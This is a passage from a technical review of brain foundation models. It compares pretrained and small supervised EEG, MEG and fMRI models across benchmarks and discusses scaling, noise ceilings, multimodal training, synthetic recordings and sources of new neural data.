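In 13 of those 25 tests, the models were trained on recordings from some people and tested on recordings from others. Pretrained models won seven of these, but only one by a clear margin. In that test, which involved four imagined movements, CBraMod scored 53% and the best small model scored 47%. In the other 12 tests, each model had a small set of labelled recordings from the person it would be tested on. Small models won ten of these, typically by 3–13 percentage points.

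Banville and colleagues fine-tuned every model with the same recipe and concluded that the pretrained ones "only marginally outperform" the rest. REVE, LaBraM and LUNA ranked highest, in that order, when each task had one dataset. When the researchers added more datasets for some tasks, CTNet, a network with 150,000 parameters and no pretraining, overtook LUNA for third place. REVE, which ranked first, has 69 million parameters in the version they tested.

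Kontras and colleagues ran a harder test, using only linear probes. On the seizure task, they scored each model by the share of seizures it detected, averaged over a wide range of false-alarm rates. A copy of CBraMod with random weights scored 0.44, because a trained probe can extract some information even from random features. Most pretrained models scored within about 0.05 of that, and the two best, REVE and NeuroLM, reached 0.55. Across the whole benchmark, EEG models did no better than general time-series models that had never trained on EEG.

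Supervised models did better than pretrained ones at sleep staging, mainly because they read many 30-second pieces of the night in sequence. When Kontras and colleagues limited the supervised models to one piece at a time, most of their lead disappeared. Replacing the pretrained models' linear probe with a small recurrent network also closed most of the gap, which more pretraining data would not have done.

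EEG-Arena is the newest of the five and the most favourable to pretraining. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* reports that pretrained models beat strong supervised ones on most of its tasks. Its ranking excludes any result from a model that had been pretrained on the test dataset.

For iEEG, the small baseline is even simpler. In Neuroprobe, a set of decoding tasks based on the BrainTreebank film recordings, a linear model using spectrograms (the strength of each frequency over time) beat earlier pretrained models on many tasks. MAPA later beat a similar baseline by only about 0.02.

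### Where pretraining helps most

The largest reported leads are in medicine. Shen and colleagues tested every model on people who were not in its training set. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, on which guessing scores 0.5:

| Task | Best pretrained model | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures (CHB-MIT) | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Sleep stages (Sleep-EDF) | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| ADHD in children | 0.79 | 0.66 |
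| Schizophrenia | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Major depression | 0.97 | 0.91 |

These gaps exaggerate the benefit, because each row compares the best of many pretrained models with a single supervised one. Some of the supervised models also performed poorly. The one for sleep staging picked the right stage out of five only 33% of the time. In *EEG-FM-Compass*, which tried eight alternatives, small models beat every pretrained model on both CHB-MIT and Sleep-EDF when tested on new people. The two benchmarks prepared the data differently and tested different models, but the choice of supervised baseline probably accounts for much of the disagreement.

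Pretrained models also did especially well in NeuralBench at decoding what people were perceiving, and REVE led on sentences, speech and video. In Shen and colleagues' tests, by contrast, a supervised network beat most pretrained models at recognising concepts, images and emotions. The difference may come from how they split the data. For these tasks, NeuralBench tests models on concepts left out of training, so a model can train on the same people it is tested on, whereas Shen and colleagues test models on people left out of training.

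EEG-Arena also trains ten of the pretrained designs from random weights, to separate the effect of pretraining from differences in design. With all the labelled data for a task, pretraining improved all ten designs and raised the average score by 8.2 percentage points, but the average gain was only 0.4 points with 2% of the labels.

Banville and colleagues suspect that pretrained models lead by so little because plentiful labels let small models catch up, and they recommend tests with about 5% of the training data. EEG-Arena ran such tests and found that the gain from pretraining shrank, possibly because models perform close to chance with or without pretraining when labels are so few. However, MEG-XL and MAPA gained most from pretraining when labels were few.

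The 8.2 points also overstate what a developer would gain. Without a pretrained model, a developer would use something like EEGNet, because a transformer with tens of millions of parameters is a poor choice for training from scratch on a small dataset. The comparison shows that pretraining improves large models, but a developer needs to know by how much a pretrained model outperforms the best small one.

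### Too little data, or too much of the same?

The best evidence that a lack of data is holding these models back also comes from EEG-Arena, which pretrained the same 69-million-parameter version of REVE on six amounts of EEG, from 600 to 30,000 hours. The average score after fine-tuning rose by 6.7 percentage points on people from the training set and by 4.2 points on new people, or about 1.2 and 0.7 points per doubling of the data. At that rate, using all 100,000–190,000 hours of public EEG outside sleep studies and the Harvard database would add one or two points for new people.

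A simple shortage of tokens does not explain every result. The largest version of REVE did worse than the smaller version in EEG-Arena, even though it has enough tokens for its size by the rule for language models. Either the rule does not apply to EEG, or REVE's tokens contain much less new information than one would expect from their number.

Redundancy between neighbouring seconds, or between sessions with the same person, would have that effect. Statisticians measure it with the effective sample size, the number of fully independent examples that would be as informative as the actual ones. For n people with m segments each, a standard formula is

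effective sample size = nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between two segments from the same person, for whatever the model is trying to learn. If ρ is 0, every segment counts in full. If ρ is 1, each person counts as one example, however long the recording. The table applies the formula to ten-second segments, with values of ρ chosen for illustration:

| Recordings | Segments | Effective size, ρ = 0.1 | Effective size, ρ = 0.001 |
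|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people × 1 hour | 36,000 | 976 | 26,500 |
| 100 people × 2 hours | 72,000 | 988 | 41,900 |
| 200 people × 1 hour | 72,000 | 1,951 | 53,000 |

When the correlation ρ between examples from the same person is 0.1, recording the same people for twice as long increases the effective sample size by about 1%, while recording twice as many people doubles it. At this correlation, 100 people provide the equivalent of at most 1,000 independent examples, however long the recordings are. A correlation of 0.1 might be reasonable for diagnosis and 0.001 for sleep staging, in line with the experiments by Bomatter and Gouk.

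In REVE's training data, more than a third of the hours come from 607 patients, most of them comatose. These patients average 37 hours each, which makes about 8 million ten-second segments in total. If ρ were 0.1, those segments would be equivalent to about 6,000 independent ones.

If models need more hours of data, longer recordings of the same patients will help, but if the recordings are repetitive, developers need new people, places and activities. Two findings suggest that the recordings lack variety. CortexMAE identified objects almost as well after its developers removed the half of its data that came from tasks and films. When Kontras and colleagues trained their seizure probes only on other datasets, every model's score fell by between a quarter and nearly half, which suggests that the features depend heavily on the hospital and its equipment.

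To decide between the two, a developer could pretrain the same model design twice, once on 10,000 hours from 250 people and once on 10,000 hours from 5,000 people, with both groups drawn from the same kind of patient. If the model trained on more people performed clearly better, that would suggest redundancy. Han and colleagues tried a small version of this with iEEG, but 16 patients were too few to give a clear answer. Only the Harvard database clearly has enough long recordings for a large version.

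### How much of the signal can be predicted?

Noise limits a model's performance no matter how much data it trains on. The noise ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could reach on a noisy measurement. The corresponding limit for a model's error is the irreducible loss, written E in the Hoffmann formula.

Suppose an electrode's response to a picture has a variance of 1, and everything else in the recording adds unrelated noise with a variance of 9. A perfect model predicts the response exactly but can't predict the noise. It explains 10% of the total variance, its predictions correlate with the recording at √0.1, or 0.32, and its mean squared error is 9. A mediocre model that captures half of the response's variance has an error of 9.5, so the perfect model's error is only about 5% lower.

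Showing the same picture several times and averaging the recordings reduces the noise and raises the ceiling:

| Repeats averaged | Noise variance | Share of variance a perfect model explains | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.32 |
| 9 | 1 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 81 | 0.11 | 90% | 0.95 |

A noise ceiling can also hide real differences between models. Suppose noise limits any model to 70% accuracy on a two-way choice. If a small model scores 66% and a large one 68%, the large model has closed half of the small model's gap to the ceiling, but its lead looks trivial on a scale that runs to 100%. Banville and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 means perfect and point out that noise makes a score of 1 unreachable, but they don't estimate the highest score a model could reach.

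More pretraining data would not improve a model that had reached the noise ceiling. REVE's scores were still rising at 30,000 hours, and decoders of pictures and words have not plateaued either, so noise cannot fully explain the results on those tasks. Noise is a more plausible explanation on tests that Banville and colleagues consider nearly saturated, such as sleep staging and abnormal EEG detection, where small and large models may tie because there is little room left to improve.

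Noise also makes scarcity worse, because a model needs more examples to learn a weak pattern than a strong one. Both problems can therefore keep a model below the noise ceiling, the highest score possible given the noise. Researchers could separate them by estimating the ceiling from repeated presentations of the same stimuli and checking how close each model gets as its pretraining data grows. If scores level off far below the ceiling, something other than noise is limiting them. Researchers could also add artificial noise to clean iEEG recordings. If extra data then helped only as much as it does with EEG, noise would explain much of the difference between the two methods.

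### Does pretraining reward the wrong thing?

As with MEG, a model that learns by filling in hidden stretches of EEG may waste capacity on noise, a risk that *EEG-FM-Compass* also raises. The usual penalty, squared error, also favours strong signals, even when weaker ones are more useful. Suppose a recording contains a slow wave with an amplitude of 20 microvolts and a fast rhythm with an amplitude of 2 microvolts. A 10% error in the slow wave's amplitude adds as much squared error as missing the fast rhythm entirely, so a model gains little from learning the fast rhythm until it reproduces the slow wave almost perfectly.

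The NeuroAtlas results fit this explanation. If general time-series models produce features as useful as those of EEG models, then EEG pretraining may mostly produce features that a model could learn from any smooth, rhythmic signal. More hours of EEG would not fix that. *LaBraM at Scale* provides more direct evidence from a run in which accuracy fell as the loss improved.

Changing the pretraining objective has not clearly helped so far. *EEG-FM-Compass* grouped its models by what they predict. Those that reconstruct the raw signal ranked from 1st to 15th, those that predict an internal representation from 7th to 18th, and those that predict codebook entries from 9th to 20th. These ranges overlap so much that the objective alone cannot determine how good a model is, though differences in size, data and design could be hiding a real effect. NeuroJEPA, which doesn't reconstruct the signal,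 gained little from extra data, while REVE, which does, kept improving.

To settle whether the training objective or the amount of data is the main limit, researchers could train one design with several objectives, each on the same series of growing datasets. Some versions should gain much more than others from each doubling of data if the objective is at fault, while all should improve at a similar rate if data is the main limit. This experiment is straightforward but expensive, and none of the five benchmarks includes it.

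### How reliable are the tests?

Some of the apparent weakness could come from the measurements, because many EEG test sets are small. NeuralBench's image task has 10 people and its mental imagery task has 9. On 40 two-way trials, a model that guesses will score 65% or more about 4% of the time, so a score of 60% is weak evidence that a model beats chance. Kontras and colleagues checked their brain–computer interface results against thresholds of this kind, and many scores above 50% were not reliably better than chance.

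Small leads are even harder to detect. Suppose one model beats another by 2 percentage points on average, but the lead varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 8 points. A study would need about 125 test subjects to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few brain–computer interface datasets have that many, which is one reason rankings change from dataset to dataset. The advantage of pretrained models in EEG-Arena is less likely to be due to chance because it is averaged over dozens of tasks.

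A model can rank high in one benchmark and low in another because their procedures differ. Versions of BIOT, an early pretrained model, had the best average ranks in EEG-Arena among models tested on bipolar recordings, in which each channel is the voltage difference between two electrodes. BIOT did poorly in NeuralBench. Banville and colleagues suggest that this was partly because they added a layer to match the channels BIOT expects and gave it a simpler output layer than its developers had used. Using the same procedure for every model makes a comparison uniform, but it can put models that need a different setup at a disadvantage.

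Some of the people who ran the benchmarks also built models tested in them. HEAR's developers ran EEG-Arena, where the larger version of HEAR ranks near the top, and BrainWave's developers ran Brain4FMs, where BrainWave has the best seizure score in the table above. This doesn't make the results wrong, but developers tend to know best how to tune their own model.

A model can also score well by detecting eye movements instead of brain activity. In studies of imagined movement, people often glance towards the cue that tells them which hand to imagine moving, and EEG electrodes pick up the eye movement. To correct for this, Kontras and colleagues removed the first second after each cue and filtered out frequencies below 4 Hz and above 40 Hz. Most pretrained models scored significantly above chance on these tasks before the correction but not after it. The correction also removes some brain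 activity, so it may be too strict.

Measurement problems could hide a real benefit from scale, but they would not make REVE's scores climb steadily as its pretraining data grew. A decisive test would use a large set of recordings that no developer can obtain, taken from new people at several hospitals, and would give every model the same tuning budget. Kontras and colleagues note that a benchmark built on public data cannot serve as an open leaderboard, because nobody can verify that a model was not pretrained on the test recordings.

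### The case for large models

Supporters of brain foundation models reply that the training collections are still new, and REVE was indeed still improving with more data at 30,000 hours. But each doubling of the data adds little, and there is only enough public EEG, excluding sleep studies and the Harvard database, for two or three more doublings.

They can also point out, with good evidence, that newer models have overtaken the simple baselines. *EEG-FM-Compass*, the benchmark in which EEGNet did so well, did not test REVE. REVE ranked first in NeuralBench and was among the best models in EEG-Arena. In NeuroAtlas, REVE and NeuroLM were often in the top three for seizures, sleep and brain–computer interfaces. Judging pretrained models by their average therefore underrates the best ones, which a developer would choose.

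A third reply is that small datasets favour small models. A network with 2,000 parameters has little room to memorise a few dozen labelled examples, and its design already incorporates much of what researchers know about EEG. The few-label tests in *EEG-FM-Compass* support this, as does the growing benefit of pretraining in EEG-Arena as labels increase. But scarce labels were a main reason for building foundation models. A model that needs thousands of labelled examples before pretraining helps does not solve the problem of scarce labels that most laboratories and clinics face.

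Small models also need much less computation to run. EEGPT, a pretrained model with about 25 million parameters, needs roughly 1,000 times as many operations as EEGNet to process a four-second recording, and fine-tuning it is about 46 times slower. If the two are equally accurate, this is a good reason to choose the small model for a wearable device.

Pretraining on a narrower set of recordings may work better for some users. MIRepNet has 5 million parameters and was pretrained on only about 50,000 examples, all of imagined movement. On three datasets of imagined movement, it beat the general-purpose pretrained models, including some trained on thousands of hours of other EEG.

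## Can other kinds of data stand in for missing recordings?

Other kinds of data can replace some missing recordings, but mostly for narrow purposes. Models of text, sound and images greatly reduce the amount of neural data a developer needs to predict how the brain responds to a known film or story. In small tests, adding EEG to a small MEG collection improved results by up to about 10 percentage points. EEG models sometimes work on MEG and sometimes fail badly. General time-series models have so far only matched EEG models. Synthetic recordings contain no information about the brain beyond what went into the model or simulator that produced them.

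### Training on EEG and MEG together

EEG and MEG pick up the same currents in the cortex, so patterns a model learns from one should help with the other. *BrainOmni* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,997 hours of EEG and 656 hours of MEG, more MEG than any MEG-only model described above used.

The main obstacle is that sensors measure different things, even within MEG. A machine can have both magnetometers, which measure the magnetic field at a point, and gradiometers, which measure how the field changes over a short distance. Many machines have one magnetometer and two gradiometers at the same spot, so their coordinates alone don't distinguish them. BrainOmni's sensor encoder therefore turns each sensor's position, orientation and type into a vector.

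The model then works in two stages. First, a tokenizer uses the signals and sensor vectors to compress any number of channels into 16 streams and converts each stream into codebook entries. During training, the tokenizer receives only a random 75% of the channels but must reconstruct all of them, so it has to learn how activity spreads across the sensors. Second, a larger network learns to predict hidden codebook entries.

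Xiao and colleagues compared a joint version of the model, with 8.4 million parameters, with versions pretrained on EEG or MEG alone. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for each class:

| Task | Input | Pretrained on that modality alone | Pretrained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal EEG | EEG | 0.807 | 0.816 |
| Six kinds of clinical event | EEG | 0.555 | 0.596 |
| Motor response | EEG | 0.737 | 0.747 |
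| Motor response | MEG | 0.683 | 0.786 |
| Autism | MEG | 0.530 | 0.606 |

MEG gained the most, as expected for the scarcer modality. The motor test had only five people, and its scores varied so much between test groups that the gain could be due to chance. The autism result is more reliable, although its score of 0.606 is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The joint model also had four times as many hours of training data as the MEG-only model. The comparison therefore shows that adding EEG is worthwhile, but not how many hours of EEG can replace an hour of MEG. To measure that, researchers would need to train MEG-only models on several amounts of data and find how much they need to match the joint model's performance.

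Most of the gain on autism depended on the sensor encoder. Without it, the joint model scored 0.549, only slightly above the MEG-only model. A version that processed every channel separately scored 0.575, so combining channels without information about their positions seems to be worse than not combining them.

The tokenizer also reconstructed recordings from a new type of MEG machine almost as well as those from familiar machines, with a correlation of 0.695 compared with 0.711. The test didn't measure decoding, which might suffer more.

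### Adding fMRI

fMRI has less in common with EEG and MEG, because it measures blood oxygen and lags behind the neurons by several seconds. Guo, Abdellatif and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-OF*, nevertheless trained one model on all three, using 37 datasets from 32,278 people.

In early versions, improvements on one modality made the others worse, which Guo and colleagues call a "modality seesaw effect". This can happen because training minimises the average error, so it favours a change that helps a lot with fMRI even if it does some harm to EEG. They reduced the problem by dividing parts of the network into sub-networks called experts. Some experts process every token, while a router chooses which of the others to use for each token, so fMRI and EEG can rely on different parameters.

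They then pretrained the smallest version, with 47.5 million parameters, without each modality in turn. The first four rows show balanced accuracy in percent, and the last shows the average error in years, for which lower is better:

| Task | Input | All three | Without fMRI | Without EEG | Without MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures | EEG | 74.0 | 71.6 | 69.1 | 70.9 |
| Abnormal EEG | EEG | 81.9 | 81.0 | 81.9 | 81.5 |
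| Alzheimer's disease | fMRI | 68.2 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 66.7 |
| ADHD | fMRI | 62.6 | 59.9 | 59.1 | 60.1 |
| Age | MEG | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.4 |

Across the study's nine tests, removing a modality other than the one being tested worsened the result in 16 of 18 cases. Oddly, removing EEG made no difference to detecting abnormal EEG, but it hurt the detection of ADHD from fMRI more than removing fMRI did. Guo and colleagues suggest that the modalities supply complementary information. A simpler explanation is that pretraining matters little for some of these tasks and many of the differences are noise. On ADHD, a small network trained from scratch scored 63.2, while the largest Brain-OF, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 63.5.

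### When the larger modality dominates

Thölke and colleagues warn that a model trained jointly on MEG and a more abundant modality may learn mainly from the more abundant one. Suppose a developer pools 100,000 hours of EEG with 1,500 hours of MEG. If training draws hours at random, only about 1.5% of them will be MEG. If the developer instead draws half of the training examples from MEG, the model will go through the MEG data about 67 times for each pass through the EEG. In language models, repeated data loses most of its value after about 16 passes.

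BrainOmni largely avoided this problem because it used only three hours of EEG for every hour of MEG, but it left out most of the public EEG. Its results therefore don't show whether adding the rest would keep improving performance on MEG.

### Moving an EEG model to MEG

An option that takes less compute is to fine-tune an already pretrained EEG model on MEG. Banville and colleagues tried this in NeuralBench with recordings of people typing, where the model had to identify each keystroke. REVE did best, though none of the models tested had trained on MEG beforehand. The comparison didn't include a copy of REVE without pretraining, so some of its lead could come from its design.

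Other EEG models have transferred poorly to MEG. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned LaBraM and CBraMod to estimate people's ages from the Cam-CAN MEG recordings. Their average errors were 13.7 and 15.7 years, compared with 8.8 for a small network trained from scratch. Cam-CAN's participants are 18 to 88 years old, so guessing the middle of that range every time would give an average error of about 17 years. An fMRI model had an average error of 8.7 years on the same task, so similarity between recording methods isn't enough to predict which models will transfer.

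How a model represents sensors may explain part of the difference. Thölke and colleagues expect transfer to be hardest for models that rely on EEG's channels or layout. REVE accepts coordinates for any sensor, whereas CBraMod learns position from the order of its channels. Pretraining on MEG also appears to work better than pretraining on EEG. MEG-XL beat LaBraM at decoding words from little labelled data, although the two models differ in design.

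Thölke and colleagues consider a compromise more practical, in which developers continue an EEG model's self-supervised training on unlabelled MEG before fine-tuning the model. The risk is negative transfer, where earlier training makes a model worse at a new task. A model trained on the blurred spatial patterns of EEG may continue to rely on them and fail to detect the finer detail in MEG.

### Borrowing from models of text, sound and images

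Developers can also take models already trained on other media and train only the part that connects them to brain activity. The best-known example is TRIBE v2, which Meta released in March 2026 (d'Ascoli, Rapin et al., 2026, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*). Three existing models, for text, video and sound, convert a film into lists of numbers that describe its content. A transformer then uses those numbers to predict fMRI activity at 20,484 points on the cortex for each second of the film.

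The model is based on just over 1,000 hours of brain data from 720 people. d'Ascoli and colleagues report that its predictions are several times more accurate than those of standard linear models. An earlier version won the 2025 Algonauts competition, in which 263 teams predicted brain responses to films, according to the documentation of Brain Encoding Response Generator, a tool that runs the model.

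TRIBE v2 needs relatively little neural data because its developers didn't have to teach it what words or pictures mean. The simplest model of this kind is

y = W × f(s) + noise

Here s is the stimulus, f(s) is the features from the existing models, and y is the response at one point in the brain. Only the weights W have to be estimated from brain recordings. With d features and n independent measurements, limited data adds an error of about σ² × d/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise.

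With 1,000 features and noise that has nine times the variance of the response, a researcher would need 90,000 measurements to keep the added error to a tenth of the response's variance. That is 50 hours of fMRI at one scan every two seconds. Real scans overlap in time and TRIBE v2 is more complicated than this formula, so 50 hours is only an illustration. But the amount of fMRI needed doesn't depend on how much text or video went into f.

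A model of brain activity itself has much more to learn. It must learn its own features from the recordings and account for activity that the stimulus did not cause, such as daydreaming, drowsiness and the effects of breathing. An fMRI model with 1 billion parameters would need about 400,000 hours of recordings if the rule for language models applied to it.

d'Ascoli and colleagues found that TRIBE v2's accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of fMRI data, so each doubling of the data improves accuracy by about the same amount, and they saw no ceiling. However, public fMRI recordings of people following stories, films, games and speech total at most about 3,000 hours, which allows only one or two more doublings.

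The model also predicts responses in people it has no data from. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images* reports that it often matched the typical response better than any one person's scan did. This test is easier than it sounds because a single scan is so noisy. At the noise level in the example above, one scan would correlate at 0.32 with the true typical response, while a model that captured only half of the variance in that response would correlate at 0.71. Predicting the average person's response also avoids the individual differences that make it hard to decode a new person's thoughts or words.

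TRIBE v2 cannot make up for most of the missing recordings, because it requires a record of what the person was watching or hearing. It therefore can't use recordings of people at rest or asleep, which make up most of the public data. Its predictions also don't indicate whether a particular patient has epilepsy.

Some decoders reuse models trained on other kinds of data. Thölke and colleagues cite NeuSpeech and MAD, which use the speech-recognition model Whisper to turn MEG into speech or text. A model like Whisper can produce plausible words even from a useless signal, so researchers need to check that accuracy falls sharply when they replace the recordings with noise.

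### Can predicted responses replace experiments?

Meta's researchers propose using TRIBE v2 for "in silico" experiments, in which scientists test an idea on predicted brain activity before, or instead of, scanning people. The model has reproduced several known results, including which brain regions respond most to faces, places, bodies and written words.

Neuroscientists disagree about how much they can learn from such models. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports on an exchange in *The Journal of Neuroscience* between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault. They debate whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body as well.

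Groups of neurons show similar patterns of activity in different individuals and in related tasks. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* argues that a model can therefore learn patterns common to many brains by pooling recordings. Sceptics reply that accurate prediction is not an explanation. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), "You can't explain one black box with another black box." AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a common example of prediction without explanation. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* contrasts it with the equations of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, which predict the shape of a nerve impulse and also show how the flow of sodium and potassium produces it.

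Whether predicted brain responses can save scanner time depends on how scientists use them. A laboratory could use TRIBE v2 to pick the ten most promising film clips out of a thousand and then scan people watching them. The predictions only have to be good enough to improve the choice, because the scans will expose any mistakes. If the laboratory skips the scans, it can't tell whether a surprising result comes from the brain or from the model.

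TRIBE v2 averages visual features across the image, which may discard information about where things appear. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that the original evaluation did not check whether the model reproduces the brain's map of the visual field, its map of sound frequencies or the area that responds to motion. A simulated experiment on the position of objects could therefore be misleading even if the model predicts responses to faces well.

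### General time-series models

Models such as Chronos-2 and MOMENT learn to predict many kinds of measurements that change over time, and need no brain recordings for pretraining. They can still learn trends, rhythms and sudden changes, which also occur in brain signals.

The best evidence for general models is that they tied with EEG models in NeuroAtlas, but this is weak evidence because most of those EEG models did about as well on the seizure task as a network with random weights. General models also have no information about where sensors are or which signals come from eye movements, and Thölke and colleagues argue that developers would have to adapt them before they could be credible models of MEG.

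### Synthetic recordings

A generative model such as FlatGPT can produce as many hours of artificial MEG as a developer wants. But if the model was trained only on the developer's own recordings, its samples add no new information about the brain.

Suppose a researcher measures the alpha rhythm in 25 people and finds an average of 10.1 cycles per second, with a standard deviation of 1. The average is uncertain by about 1/√25, or 0.2. The researcher fits a simple model to these measurements and generates a million artificial people from it. Their average will be almost exactly 10.1, but the true average in the population could still be 9.9. The million samples make the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate.

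Information theory states this generally. Let B be the facts about the brain, D the real recordings and S the synthetic ones. If S depends only on D and random numbers, then

I(B; D, S) = I(B; D)

where I is the amount of information that the recordings provide about B. A generator can also lose information. If a rare type of seizure appears only twice in the real data, the generator may never produce it.

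Synthetic recordings can still help when they bring in knowledge from somewhere else:

- **Data the developer can't obtain:** a hospital could train a generator on private recordings and release its samples. These would be new to outside developers, but the hospital would have to check that the generator had not memorised any patients.
- **Known variations:** a developer can shift electrode positions slightly, as REVE's developers did, or remove channels to create new versions of a recording.
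- **Physics:** a simulator can calculate what sensors would record from activity at a chosen place in the brain.

A simulator for EEG or MEG uses the formula x = L × s + noise, where s is the activity at each place in the brain, x is the sensor readings, and L is a matrix that describes how the signals travel through the head. Because the researcher chooses s, the brain activity behind every simulated recording is known, which is almost never true of real recordings. This makes simulations useful for training a model to locate activity and for testing whether a method works. But physics determines only L, so the researcher has to decide what realistic brain activity looks like, and a model trained on the simulations will learn those assumptions.

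Even generated samples that add no information can give a small model extra examples for learning to imitate a larger one, or balance a dataset in which one class is rare. They help by making better use of the existing recordings, much as repeated passes over the data do. None of the large brain models described above relied on generated recordings for pretraining.

### Which substitutes have the strongest evidence?

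The table ranks the substitutes by how well researchers have shown that they work:

| Rank | Substitute | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Features from text, sound and image models | Accurate fMRI predictions for new people and new stimuli | Requires a known stimulus |
| 2 | Joint training on EEG and MEG | Higher scores in all five of BrainOmni's comparisons | Small tests, and the joint model had more data |
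| 3 | Joint training with fMRI as well | Worse results in most cases when Brain-OF lost a modality | Small, sometimes odd differences |
| 4 | Fine-tuning an EEG model on MEG | REVE's first place on typing | Two other EEG models failed at estimating age |
| 5 | General time-series models | A tie with EEG models in NeuroAtlas | The EEG models were weak |
| 6 | Synthetic recordings | Sound reasons to expect help from simulators and private data | No demonstration in a large brain model |

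The best choice depends on the task as well as the rank. Someone studying how the brain processes films would start with features from existing models, but those features would help little in diagnosing autism from MEG. A developer working on that diagnosis would do better to add EEG to the pretraining data and include a description of every sensor in the model's input.

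## Can more recordings be collected or unlocked?

Far more neural data exists than researchers can obtain. US hospitals may record as much EEG each month as all the public archives hold, and makers of consumer headbands have tens of millions of hours. Most patients and customers did not agree to share their recordings for AI training, and companies have little reason to release them. New recording campaigns are much smaller, at 10,000–14,000 hours each, but they collect waking data across many tasks, which public archives lack.

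### Hospital archives

A single sleep clinic can hold as much EEG as a national archive. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained SleepFM, a model of overnight sleep studies, on about 585,000 hours of recordings from 65,000 people (*Nature Medicine*, January 2026). The recordings include EEG, heart, muscle and breathing signals. About 35,000 of the people were patients at one Stanford clinic. At one nine-hour night per patient, that clinic supplied roughly 315,000 hours, slightly more than the EEG in the US National Sleep Research Resource.

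Clinical archives also come with medical records that show what happened to each patient later. SleepFM used one night of sleep recordings to rank people's future risk of 130 conditions, with a concordance of at least 0.75 for each. This means that, given two patients, it assigned the higher risk to the one who fell ill first at least 75% of the time. Its concordance for dementia was 0.85. These predictions also use heart and breathing signals, so they don't measure the value of the EEG alone.

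Epilepsy wards and intensive care units produce even more hours, because monitoring can continue for days. Sun and colleagues count 250,000 continuous EEG recordings in the US each year. If each lasted 24 hours, and each of the other EEG tests lasted half an hour, the total would be about 6.4 million hours a year. Pooling a tenth of one year's recordings would more than double the public supply, if hospitals had kept them in full.

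Intracranial recordings would need the fewest patients. At DIVER-1's average of about 140 hours per patient, around 440 patients would provide the 62,000 hours that a 1-billion-parameter model needs under the language-model rule. A group of large epilepsy centres could plausibly gather recordings from that many patients using past admissions.

### Consumer headbands

The figure of tens of millions of hours comes from a year-long investigation by *Science* and the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network, published in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* reports it as the total accumulated by consumer neurotechnology companies. The total is for the industry, so no single developer can train on all of it.

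The amount known to have gone into a model is much smaller. *Muse sleep band users weren't told their brain data was training AI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that Interaxon, which makes the Muse headband, trained a brain foundation model on about 50,000 hours of its users' EEG, or about 6,000 eight-hour nights.

A headband of this kind has about four EEG electrodes, on the forehead and around the ears. With one-second patches, each hour yields 14,400 tokens, a fifth as many as a clinical EEG. Even so, 20 million hours would provide 288 billion tokens, enough for a model with 14 billion parameters under the language-model rule.

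Those tokens would mostly teach a model about sleep. A few electrodes can pick up the slow waves of deep sleep and the other large rhythms that distinguish sleep stages. Many customers also wear a headband night after night, so a model could learn how one person's sleep changes over months or years. Hospital archives rarely allow this, since most patients have only one or two recordings. Beacon Biosignals, a company that measures EEG during sleep, looks for changes that appear years before the symptoms of Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease, according to *Beacon Biosignals is mapping the brain during sleep*. It has bought a home sleep-testing firm that serves over 100,000 patients a year. Home tests for sleep apnoea usually record no EEG, but if Beacon added it, one night from each patient would provide about 800,000 hours a year.

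A model can't learn from sleep recordings what brain activity looks like when someone reads, speaks or reaches for a cup. Headband electrodes also cover too little of the head to locate activity well. REVE lost about half its accuracy at identifying imagined speech when it had only eight channels, and a headband has four. The signals are noisier too. Hanley and colleagues note that wearable sensors are highly sensitive to jaw and face movements and to poor skin contact.

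Recordings made without a task can still be useful for other purposes. For example, resting fMRI helped CortexMAE learn to identify objects. A company with an archive of sleep EEG could test whether the same is true of its recordings by pretraining a model on them and fine-tuning it on a public dataset of people who were awake.

### New recording campaigns

The largest announced academic campaign is the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which began on November 2, 2026. Its researchers plan to record about 14,000 hours from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are paying for it, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reports that, as of November 11, the team was still waiting for an ethics board's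 approval to recruit participants.

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) page describes the first of ten planned campaigns, in which each participant will do the same tasks in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner and in a wearable MEG helmet. Participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The two machines record at different times, so the researchers must use the shared tasks to match the recordings. They hope that a model constrained by both fMRI's spatial detail and MEG's timing will be more precise than either method alone and approach what electrodes inside the skull would show, but this is still a hypothesis.

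If the hours are split evenly, the project will produce 7,000 hours of MEG, about three to six times the public total. At the token rates used earlier, the MEG and fMRI together would support a model with about 520 million parameters. The project will also record each person for unusually long, about 140 hours, which suits decoding what someone sees or hears better than diagnosing people outside the dataset. The institute plans to make the data freely available to researchers, with controlled access where necessary, and to measure how the model improves as data grows. MEG research currently has no such scaling study.

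According to the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Grant from Meta for the Digital Brain Project* (2026), Meta is funding the similarly named Digital Brain Project, an academic project at Columbia University, Western University and the University of Glasgow that will collect 7-tesla fMRI to improve models of vision.

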